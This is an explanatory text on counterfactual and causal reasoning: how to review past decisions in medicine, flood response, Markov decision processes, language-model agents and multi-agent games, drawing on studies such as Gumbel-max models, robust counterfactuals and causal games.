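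The method needs a causal diagram and assumes that hidden variables are independent, so it does not cover an unrecorded phone call that affects both the warning and the danger. It also does not help decide which link is right. But a reviewer who sees three answers for Alice can at least ask a doctor whether patients who respond badly to a low dose usually respond badly to a higher one.

### What physical structure adds

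Sometimes there are good reasons to prefer one link. Balestriero and colleagues consider a boat that picks a heading while an unseen current pushes it. Before the boat sets off, a world model can predict only where it will end up on average over all the currents it might meet. Afterwards, the gap between the prediction and the actual position reveals how far the current carried it. To estimate where another heading would have led, they add to the observed outcome the difference between the model's two predictions:

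estimate for a′ = observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a.

For example, if the model predicts 10 metres east for the actual heading and 14 for the alternative, and the boat ends up 7 metres east, the estimate for the alternative heading is 7 + 14 − 10 = 11 metres east. This is the same arithmetic that gave Joe's exam score in the linear model of the previous section. It is exact whenever the effects of the action and the hidden disturbance are additive.

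In mechanics, a disturbance often has nearly the same effect whichever action is taken. A boat's engine and the current are separate forces, and the engine changes the current's effect only by moving the boat to where the current is different. Over a short time the boat doesn't move far, so this interaction is small. Balestriero and colleagues proved that the share of the disturbance's effect that the estimate misses shrinks at least as fast as the square of the duration. Halving a sufficiently short time step therefore cuts the upper limit on the error to about a quarter. They also proved that no method using the same information can improve on this rate for all such systems.

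The tests used images from simulators in which a hidden fault or force disturbed each action. On a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a container of liquid, ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. The correction raised this to 86–96% without retraining. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the actual outcome explained only about 50%, so most of the improvement came from using that outcome. For an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

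The corrected model was also used for hindsight planning, which means searching for an action that would have reached a goal under the disturbance that actually occurred. It found such an action in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the same model without the correction and 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome. A planner that had the true simulator and also knew the disturbance always succeeded.

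The method fails when the disturbance changes how strongly the action affects the outcome. Suppose a worn motor delivers half the command instead of all of it. A command of 10 then moves the boat 5 metres, and a command of 20 would have moved it 10, but the rule predicts 5 + 20 − 10 = 15. When the researchers gave the robot hand faults of this kind, the corrected model explained at most 11% of the variance, while the uncorrected model explained over 40%.

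Sudden changes cause trouble too, for example when a robot touches a block under one command and misses it under another. So do unsuitable measurements such as raw images, because adding and subtracting them produces a blurred second boat instead of a boat in a new place. The records can also mislead the model about the action's effect, as when a skipper felt the current and steered against it. If a new, unrelated disturbance arises at every step, what the model learned from the last one doesn't help it choose the next action.

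For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule can give impossible answers. For last night's rescue, it gives 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 as the chance of a rescue if the agency had issued a warning, but the records limit that chance to between 0 and 0.5.

Ordinary records can reveal some of these problems. For instance, if outcomes vary more after large commands than after small ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But records can never confirm that the interaction is small. That requires knowing where the disturbance enters the system, using a trusted simulator, or trying two actions while the same disturbance lasts. All the published tests were in simulation, where the true counterfactual is available for comparison.

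### Do treatment decisions need counterfactuals?

Some researchers want doctors to use these quantities when choosing treatments, while others think this would kill patients. The dispute centres on a hypothetical drug in Mueller and Pearl (2022), *Personalized Decision Making*. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survived with the drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. In a later survey of patients who chose for themselves, 70% of each sex took the drug.

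| Survival | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: given the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Trial: not given the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: chose the drug | 70% | 27% |
| Survey: avoided the drug | 70% | 70% |

When men can choose, 70% take the drug and 70% of those survive, so men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men. That equals the survival rate among men given the drug in the trial, so the men who would have avoided it must all die when the trial assigns it to them. Similarly, men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. That equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so the men who would have chosen it must all die when they don't get it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. By the same reasoning, it saves 28% of women and kills none.

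The survey changes conclusions about individual cases just as much. Based on the trial alone, someone who died without the drug had between a 35% and 62% chance of being saved by it. Adding the survey data shows that a man who chose not to take the drug and died would certainly have died with it too, while a woman in the same situation would certainly have survived with it.

Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man faces a serious risk that the trial did not reveal. Their best argument is that researchers can use this information to decide where to look. If a test could identify the men the drug would kill, doctors could withhold it from them, and 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

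Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor follows the maxim "first, do no harm" and treats only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. For men, the chance of benefit is 49% and the chance of harm is 21%. Because 49% is less than three times 21%, the doctor withholds the drug, and 210 of every 1,000 men survive instead of 490. A doctor who picks the treatment with the higher survival rate gets the best result possible with the information available.

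Dawid and Senn also doubt that real data could ever support the calculation, which requires the trial and the survey to cover the same kind of people, with the same preferences about treatment. In one arthritis study, two sub-studies with nearly identical designs gave different results even among patients on the same drug. The example is also odd because it depends on men who always know which choice would certainly kill them. According to Dawid and Senn, only extreme patterns like this one give exact shares of benefit and harm. With less extreme survey figures, they get ranges of 28% to 40% for benefit and 0% to 12% for harm.

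A later reply weakens Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual analysis can find the danger. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out that the survey records an ordinary fact about each patient, the treatment he or she would choose. The drug lowers survival from 70% to zero among men who would avoid it. Comparing survival rates within that group reveals the harm without counterfactuals, and a doctor who asks each man his preference and follows it achieves the 70% survival that Mueller and Pearl hoped to get from a test. Sarvet and Stensrud also proved that counterfactual analysis and this kind of comparison always detect harm in the same situations when analysts can properly combine a trial and a survey.

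What remains is a disagreement about values. The share who benefit minus the share who are harmed equals the average effect, which for men is 49% − 21% = 28%. If a death that the drug causes counts exactly as much as a death that it prevents, only the average effect matters, and the trial is enough. If a death that the drug causes counts λ times as much, the score for treatment is

benefit − λ × harm = average effect − (λ − 1) × harm.

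With λ = 3, men score 28% − 2 × 21% = −14%. Any λ above about 2.3 gives a negative score. With the trial data alone, the harm could be anywhere between 0% and 21%, so the score at λ = 3 could range from −14% to 28%, and the data would not settle whether to treat.

Whether counting harm separately is reasonable depends on the decision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection based on Russian roulette, in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. A rule might give only half as much credit for being saved by the safer gun as for being saved by the other one. If the two outcomes are independent, this rule absurdly recommends the gun that kills more often.

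But suppose the same numbers apply to a judge deciding whether to demand bail, so that 1/6 of defendants would be rearrested if released without it and 1/7 if they had to pay it. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks that coercing people into a worse outcome is more serious than failing to prevent one could reasonably release defendants without bail, although slightly more of them would be rearrested.

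Koch and colleagues proved that such preferences are consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the decision-maker ranks whole sets of potential outcomes and not just the outcomes that occur. This answers the charge of incoherence, but not the objection about lost lives. Sarvet and Stensrud note in an earlier review, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), that when the outcome is death, a policy that counts harm separately will in general let more people die. When the options have equal survival rates, the extra weight on harm only breaks a tie and causes no additional deaths. This is the case for the two treatments in the first section, one of which killed patients who would have lived without it.

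Giving harm extra weight also raises the problem of the unknown overlap. Koch and colleagues report that the expected value of a policy is identified only if the decision-maker's utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome. A utility that penalises harm more than it rewards benefit is not additive. A hospital that wants to use one must either accept a range of scores or defend an assumption, such as monotonicity, that its data cannot prove.

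## Reviewing a past sequence of decisions

The cases so far involved a single decision, but responding to a flood or treating an illness takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. When the outcome is bad, a reviewer wants to know which decisions, if changed, would have altered it. The reviewer also wants to know whether the agency showed bad judgement or had bad luck, which requires a separate calculation.

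### From one decision to many

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The outcome of a run is the sum of its rewards. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

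Suppose an embankment is either sound or leaking. Each hour, the flood agency either sends its repair crew to reinforce the embankment or holds the crew back. The figures are again invented.

| Embankment now | Action | Chance of a leak an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Hold | 40% |
| Sound | Reinforce | 20% |
| Leaking | Hold | 90% |
| Leaking | Reinforce | 30% |

One night the bank was sound at first, and the agency held the crew back for two hours. The bank began to leak in the first hour and was still leaking at the end of the second, when the river peaked and flooded a street.

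The table is enough to plan for the next flood, but it can't show what a different decision would have done that night. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, add the missing part by giving each step a structural equation, S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t). Here S is the state, A is the action, and U_t is the hidden variable for step t. They then build a counterfactual Markov decision process:

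1. For each step, infer U_t from the actual state, action and next state.
2. With this updated distribution of U_t, recompute the probability of each next state, for every state and action that an alternative run might have involved at that step.
3. Join the steps together. The probabilities now differ from step to step, because each step had its own luck.

If the embankment follows the rule that many simulators use, a leak occurs when a hidden number between 0 and 1 is below the chance in the table. In the first hour the bank leaked when the chance was 40%, so the number was below 0.4. Reinforcing would have led to a leak only if the number was below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%. In the second hour the number was below 0.9, so a leaking bank would have kept leaking after reinforcement with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 33%. A bank that was still sound would have leaked with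 probability 0.4 / 0.9 = 44% after holding and 0.2 / 0.9 = 22% after reinforcing.

If the agency had changed only its first decision, the chance of a leak at the peak would have been 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 44% = 72%. The second decision mattered more, since changing it alone would have cut the chance to 33%. Changing both would have cut it to 28%.

Holding the crew back was also a poor decision given what the agency knew, because the leak was visible and waiting tripled the risk. If the crew had instead reinforced the bank in the second hour and it had kept leaking, the hidden number for that hour would have been below 0.3. The best single change would then have been to reinforce in the first hour too, but the chance of a leak at the peak would still have been 83%, so the agency would mostly have had bad luck.

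Reviewers can use the counterfactual probabilities to judge whether a change would have helped, but they need the original table to judge whether the agency had reason to make it. They need to keep these questions separate, especially because people who know how a case ended tend to overrate how predictable it was.

### Searching for a few changes

Two decisions with two options each give only four plans, but 20 decisions with ten options each give 10²⁰. Tsirtsis and colleagues look for the best alternative that changes at most k of the actual actions, and they find it by working backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still available, and let a be the action that somebody actually took at that step. Then

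h(s, r, c) = max { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), max over a′ ≠ a of [R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)] }

where R is the reward and P is the counterfactual probability for that step. The first term keeps the actual action, and the second uses up one change. When c reaches zero, only the first term remains. For n states, m actions and T steps, the work grows in proportion to n²mTk, which is manageable for small models.

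The search returns a strategy instead of a fixed list of changes because the best action depends on the state the alternative run would have reached. One bad run can therefore produce many different lists. In tests on artificial data with high randomness, the number of lists rose rapidly with k, so a small k is better if a person has to read them.

The researchers also applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. The state was the severity of a patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the week's session. With up to three of these choices changed, most patients would have done only slightly better, which suggests that the therapists had chosen well. For a fifth of patients, the average outcome would have improved by more than 3%.

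For one patient the improvement was 9.5%. The model mainly recommended replacing sessions on cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine and revise their thoughts, with sessions on behavioural activation, in which they plan activities. It did so most consistently after the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial thought this sensible, because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe. Still, therapists know much more about a patient than a five-level score can show. If they chose restructuring for patients who were coping better in ways the score didn't capture, the model would misestimate the effect of both themes.

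Counting changes makes less sense when the decision is an amount, such as a dose of insulin, because even the smallest adjustment counts as a change. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) instead add up the proportional change in each dose, and train a program to improve the outcome while keeping this total small. Their method can keep a doctor's rules, such as giving 0.03 units whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. It uses no causal model and draws new random events for each alternative run, so its results are forecasts rather than counterfactuals.

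### The Gumbel-max model

With only two states, it is easy to turn a hidden number into an outcome. With more, the analyst must decide which part of the range from 0 to 1 belongs to which state, and this choice affects the answer. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
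|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If the analyst lays the outcomes out in numerical order, the actual outcome of 2 means that the hidden number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, a number in that range produces outcome 3, or outcome 4 if the analyst swaps the positions of outcomes 3 and 4. Both orders reproduce the table, but outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

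Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that excludes such answers, which they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch from the actual one to another only if the alternative action raises the probability of the other outcome relative to that of the actual one. Here this rules out outcome 3 and allows outcomes 2 and 4. They then give a model that satisfies the condition:

S_{t+1} = the state s with the largest value of log P(s | S_t, A_t) + G_{t,s}

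Each possible next state gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus G, and the state with the highest score becomes the next state. The bonuses are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which the analyst can produce by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting G = −log(−log u). With this distribution, each state occurs with exactly its specified probability. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws bonuses that give the actual next state the highest score, keeps the bonuses fixed, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and checks which state now has the highest score.

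The Gumbel-max model became the usual choice because it works with any list of probabilities and is easy to sample from. In 2019 Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could reproduce any such list. With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so the model gives the same answers as the embankment calculation above. For the single flood night, it gives a probability of 1/2 that a warning would have averted the rescue, the lowest value consistent with the records.

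It is still one of many assumptions that fit the same data. Across all the mechanisms that fit the embankment table, changing the second decision would have left a 22–33% chance of a leak at the peak, and changing the first would have left a 33–72% chance. Changing the second decision is at least as good under any of these mechanisms, so the advice here doesn't depend on which one the analyst assumes, although the exact probabilities do.

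Another problem, described in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), is that the alternative run can move so far from the actual one that the actual run no longer influences the result. In the Gumbel-max model, this happens when none of the states that could come next in the alternative run could have come next in the actual one. The actual transition then provides no information about their bonuses, and the program returns an ordinary forecast labelled as a counterfactual. A low limit on the number of changes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

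Oberst and Sontag also show how an unrecorded variable can distort the whole analysis. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the records, and trained a program to recommend treatment. Its strategy scored higher than the simulated doctors' on standard estimates, although it was much worse. About 10% of patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the program's strategy.

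In one of those cases, the program would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it did not account for glucose. The counterfactual was wrong, but it drew attention to a case where a doctor with the full chart could have spotted this flaw.

### The fewest changes that hold in the worst case

A reviewer who distrusts the Gumbel-max assumption can look for changes to the decisions that would have helped under any plausible mechanism. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives a method for finding such changes while also allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities.

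The method first puts an interval around each transition probability. The intervals are wide enough to contain all the true values at once with a stated confidence, which was 90% in most experiments. The method then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of each alternative transition across all transition probabilities within these intervals and all causal models that satisfy its assumptions.

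When the actual and alternative choices have no possible next state in common, the calculation is the same as for the unknown overlap in a single decision. If the actual transition had probability q and the alternative one has probability p, the counterfactual probability is at least (p + q − 1) / q, or zero if that is negative, and at most p / q, or one if that is more than one. The method uses the ends of the intervals for p and q that make this range widest. Lally and colleagues also derived formulas for the other cases. Without these formulas, a program would have to consider every way of assigning a next state to each state and action, of which there are 16⁶⁴ on a grid with 16 squares and four moves.

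The last step is a backward search like the one above, except that it assumes the least favourable probabilities for each action:

V(s, t, k) = max over a of min over P of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) V(s′, t + 1, k′)]

Here k is the number of changes still available, and k′ equals k if a is the actual action and k − 1 otherwise. The reviewer sets a target for the total reward, and the method returns the smallest number of changes that would have met the target on average, even in the worst case. After a run that went well, the reviewer can reverse the calculation to find which decisions the success depended on.

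The researchers checked the ranges using the fact that what a strategy would have earned, averaged over many past runs, must equal what it earns in general. In one test, an agent had to cross a four-by-four grid to reach a goal while avoiding a fire, and it moved in the chosen direction 90% of the time. The best strategy earns 333 on average. The method gave a range of 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs, and 241 to 389 with a million. Even with exact probabilities, the range was 249 to 387, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unknown mechanism.

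In the main comparison, Lally and colleagues used 100,000 recorded runs to find better strategies for 100 past runs, then measured how those strategies would have done under the worst mechanism compatible with the true probabilities. The table gives the average reward ± the standard deviation across the 100 runs.

| Task | Exact probabilities known | Interval method | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
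| GridWorld, 90% reliable moves | 283 ± 104 | 283 ± 104 | 227 ± 233 |
| GridWorld, 40% reliable moves | −21.1 ± 138 | −21.9 ± 139 | −56.6 ± 165 |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes | 34.7 ± 18.5 | 34.6 ± 18.5 | −4.8 ± 49.5 |
| Aircraft, avoiding a collision | −11.1 ± 326 | −24.6 ± 344 | −78.3 ± 408 |

The interval method did almost as well as a search with exact probabilities, and better on average than Gumbel-max in all four tasks. But the results varied widely between runs, and an average over 100 runs is uncertain by about a tenth of the runs' standard deviation. If we treat the averages as independent, the advantage is clear for Frozen Lake and fairly clear for the first grid, but could be chance for the aircraft. The test also favours the interval method, which was designed to do well in the worst case. If the Gumbel-max assumption were correct for a real system, strategies based on it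 could do better there.

Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many changes were needed to reach a target, particularly in the first grid and the aircraft task. A reviewer who relied on it might conclude that one different decision would have been enough, even though it would not have been under other mechanisms that fit the same data.

In one run on the grid, the agent moved into the fire. With one change allowed, the method altered the second move so that the agent headed back towards the start. Most alternative runs then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method altered the move that had led into the fire, and over 60% of alternative runs reached the goal. These figures are for a deliberately unfavourable mechanism. The number of decisions that would have had to change depends on whether the reviewer is asking how to avoid a disaster or how to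 achieve a success, so the reviewer should choose the target before running the search.

The worst-case guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The analyst knows which transitions are possible, even if their probabilities are uncertain.
- Counterfactual stability holds, and so does a form of monotonicity. Having seen an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative run, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't cannot become more likely.
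- Nothing unrecorded influenced both the decisions and what followed. Lally and colleagues leave that problem to future work, so the method would not have caught the missing glucose readings.
- The model has a finite list of states, and the decision-maker can observe them.

The guarantee also applies to the expected reward, so a recommended change could still have failed that night. It holds only with the stated confidence, because the true probabilities may lie outside their intervals.

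### Reviewing a language-model agent

Agents built on language models make a growing share of the decisions that people review. These agents read a situation as text and write out what to do. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token a probability, and the software draws one at random. If the software draws with the Gumbel-max rule and saves the random bonuses that the rule adds to the tokens' log-probabilities, a reviewer can change the instructions and replay the agent with the same bonuses. As with a saved simulator run, the reviewer has no hidden variables left to infer.

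Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that replaying tokens can miss the meaning of a decision. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The question is whether it would also have been cautious if it had met a lion. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal. Because the agent chose "2" before, replaying the tokens makes "2" more likely again, which makes a cautious agent appear reckless.

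Their alternative attaches a label to each action, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and keeps the hidden variable behind that label fixed. The method infers the variable from what the agent did, works out which label the variable would produce in the new situation, and favours actions that fit that label. A person can define the labels, or another language model can propose them. The method needs only samples of the agent's output, so it also works for models whose inner workings are secret.

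In one test, the researchers altered a language model so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The profession changed in 4% of cases with the label method and 40% with token replay. In a second test, they changed a word in the prompt for an online comment, and the comment's main emotion changed in 2–5% of cases with the label method and 32–37% with token replay. The label method's advantage was smaller when a language model chose the labels. In the emotion test, the rates were then 27–41% with the label method and 54–67% with token replay.

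These results show that the method keeps the label stable, as it was designed to, but not that its answers are closer to what the model would have written. If a model tends to turn a surgeon into a nurse when the subject is a woman, token replay reveals the bias, but the label method can hide it. Token replay is therefore the right method for finding out how the software would have behaved, while labels are needed to find out whether the same intention would have carried over. The tests also used small models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, which are far less capable than current agents.

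When an agent acts on the outside world, a reviewer also has to reconstruct the world's hidden variables. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that sets up a 5G mobile network according to an operator's written request and then reports how the network performed. To estimate what would have happened with a different request, the method reruns the agent on that request with its saved random draws, uses a neural network to infer the conditions the mobile network faced, runs a simulator under those conditions, and has the agent write a new report.

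They compared the results with the true counterfactual, which they could obtain because the "real" network was itself a more detailed simulation. Across 100 test cases, the average error in data throughput was 0.15 for the counterfactual method, 0.28 for trying the new request on the "real" network and 0.33 for trying it on the simulator. A fresh trial does worse even on the "real" network because it runs under different conditions. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the counterfactual report as the closest to the truth in 92% of cases.

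The inferred conditions are uncertain, so the researchers also produce a small set of possible reports. The operator chooses a limit on the share of sets that contain no acceptable report. To keep the share below that limit, the researchers used 150 cases with known answers to decide when to stop adding reports to a set. In tests, the share closely followed the limit. The guarantee covers only requests and conditions like those in the calibration cases, and all the cases came from one type of simulated network.

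### Responsibility is a further question

A search for helpful changes can find only actions that the model contains. If the embankment model includes the flood agency's crew but not the water company that could have opened a sluice, the search will find only changes the agency could have made. These may help the agency improve, but they don't show that it was to blame. Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, treats finding improvements and assigning responsibility as separate problems. One part of the thesis finds moments when different actions could have led to better results, so that decision-makers can learn from them. Another models how observers divide responsibility between a person and an AI system that jointly drive a car, and compares the model's predictions with people's judgements.

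When several parties act, considering each party's counterfactual separately doesn't divide responsibility fairly. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, and either car stopping would have prevented the crash. If each car's responsibility were the amount by which its braking would have cut the risk, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.4. Their sum exceeds the whole risk because both shares include the cases in which both cars would have stopped.

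Mu and Najib divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. They first work out the risk of a crash when some cars keep to what they did and the others do their best to avoid it:

| Cars that keep to not braking | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
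| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the first car before the second raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6, and adding it after the second raises the risk from 0.2 to 1. Its share is the average of the two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars would have slid into each other even if both had braked. The first car's share is larger because it was better able to stop.

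The calculation uses the risks that follow from each car's strategy and doesn't update them on what happened in a particular crash. That makes no difference here, because neither car tried its brakes, so the crash gave no evidence of whether they would have worked. It could matter in other cases. If the first car had braked and skidded, a reviewer would know that its brakes had failed that time, but this method would give it the same share as on a night when it stopped safely.

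Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Their shares do not depend on who had the right of way or what each car could see, and the better driver would get the larger share even if the other had run a red light. A court or an inquiry could use the figures as evidence of how much each party could have prevented, but it would still have to decide what each should have done.

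## Comparing strategies when other people respond

The embankment model treated everything outside the flood agency as a fixed set of probabilities. That works for a river, but residents, firms and opponents may change their strategies when they learn that someone else has changed theirs. An analyst who changes one party's strategy in a branch and keeps everyone else's the same can rank the options in the wrong order.

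Based on the records of 1,000 flood nights, warning every time looks better than warning only when the river rises fast. Rescues would be needed on 8% of nights with the first strategy and on 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% with the second. But the agency warned on only 24% of those nights. If residents who hear the siren every time begin to ignore it, and warnings lose half their effect, the rescue rate after a warning would be 45% with a fast rise and 3.75% with a slow one. Warning every time would then lead to rescues on 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 3.75% = 12% of nights. The selective strategy would be better, because its 10% estimate should still hold: it warns about as often as the agency did before, so residents have little reason to change their habits.

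Still, 8% is the right estimate for the first night of the new strategy, when nobody in the town knows about it. Analysts can hold other people's strategies fixed when those people cannot see the change or have no time to adapt to it. Many reviews of a single past decision meet this condition. For example, if the agency had warned last night instead of waiting, residents would have responded as they usually do to a siren.

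### Causal games

Hammond and colleagues developed causal games to distinguish these two kinds of comparison. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions made by particular players. The analyst specifies the players' payoffs but not their decision rules, which the players set by choosing strategies. Analysts usually assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

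The diagram of the game also has a node for each player's strategy and for each set of probabilities or payoffs. An arrow from one of these nodes to a player's strategy means that the player takes it into account when choosing. The analyst can therefore make a change in two places:

- A post-policy change alters a decision after the players have fixed their strategies ("policies"). The analyst solves the game first and then makes the change.
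- A pre-policy change alters the game while the players can still adapt. The analyst makes the change first and then solves the new game.

What separates them is the players' information when they choose their strategies, and the order of moves in the game doesn't matter.

The main example is a job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, using an automated system that has data on the worker's education but not their temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

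In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. To verify it, check that nobody gains by changing strategy alone:

- Half of the graduates are hard-working, so the firm gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average by hiring them and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 by rejecting them.
- A hard-working person gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0 without one.
- A lazy person gets 5 − 2 = 3 with a degree and 0 without one.

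The table applies the paper's payoffs to two changes, closing the university and deciding who attends by a lottery that gives each worker a 50% chance. Hammond and colleagues calculate the outcome of the lottery when the firm adapts, and the other changed outcomes follow from the same arithmetic.

| Average payoff | Worker, firm's rule frozen | Firm, rule frozen | Worker, firm adapts | Firm adapts |
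|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| University closes | 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Lottery for places | 1.75 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.5 |

If the university closes and the firm keeps its hiring rule, the firm rejects everybody. If the firm adapts its rule, it hires everybody, because the lack of a degree is no longer evidence of laziness. Closing the university is therefore the worst of the three options for workers if the rule stays fixed and the best if the firm adapts. The frozen figures are right until somebody updates the hiring system, and the others are right after that.

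The answer also depends on which equilibrium the players were in. In another equilibrium of the same game, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees, so closing the university changes nothing. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium that fits the evidence. For example, if a worker is forced to attend university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's average payoff could be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on how the firm treats graduates.

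For a counterfactual, the analyst infers the hidden variables from the actual case, as in any structural model, but must also decide how much the actual strategies reveal about the hypothetical ones. Hammond and colleagues describe two rules for this. The simpler is to recompute every strategy after a pre-policy change. The other is to keep any strategy the change could not have affected, which preserves more of the evidence but takes more work.

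### Changes that only some people can see

A change is often visible to some players and hidden from others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to these cases. For example, a worker might have a second job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas it hasn't disclosed. The analyst solves the game as the least-informed players see it, fixes their strategies, applies the next change, and solves again for the players who know about that change.

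Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice and Bob cooperate with each other, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five. The authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both cooperate, but they tell only Alice. Bob still defects, because under the rules he knows, defecting is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice now believes that mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. If she cooperates half the time, the prisoners serve an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years between them, up from 4, even though the authorities only shortened a sentence.

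A change of strategy can also help only because other players see it. In another of their examples, one of the first player's options gives a lower payoff than the alternative whatever the second player does, and the first player gets 2 in the only equilibrium. If the first player publicly commits to the inferior option before the game, the second player's best response changes and the first player gets 3. An analyst who held the second player's strategy fixed would predict a payoff below 2 and reject the commitment.

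Freezing can fail even when the other side sees nothing, if both sides run the same software. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses two identical copies of an AI agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. With the sentences above, if one copy's choice stays fixed, the other always saves at least a year by defecting. But the copies choose alike, so each will serve one year if both cooperate or two if both defect. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Evidential decision theorists think it should, while causal decision theorists consider only what the choice causes. A developer comparing two versions of the software can avoid this dispute, because an update changes both copies.

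### The Lucas critique

Economists know the same problem as the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments compared policies with large statistical models of how consumers and firms had behaved in the past. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that this behaviour was people's best response to the policies they expected, so it would change if the policies did. He wrote the economy's next state as

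y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), e_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy settings, e a random shock, and λ the rule by which the government sets policy. The numbers that describe people's behaviour, θ, depend on that rule. The models he criticised treated them as constants.

His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own goods before they know what has happened to prices in general, so they mistake part of an unexpected general rise for higher demand and produce more. In simplified form,

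output above its trend = c × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, as they have for years. A year with 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and the records show a dependable link between the two. A model fitted to these records would predict that 4% inflation every year keeps output 1% higher. But people would come to expect 4%, and output would return to its trend. Erratic inflation would also make c smaller, because sellers would attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

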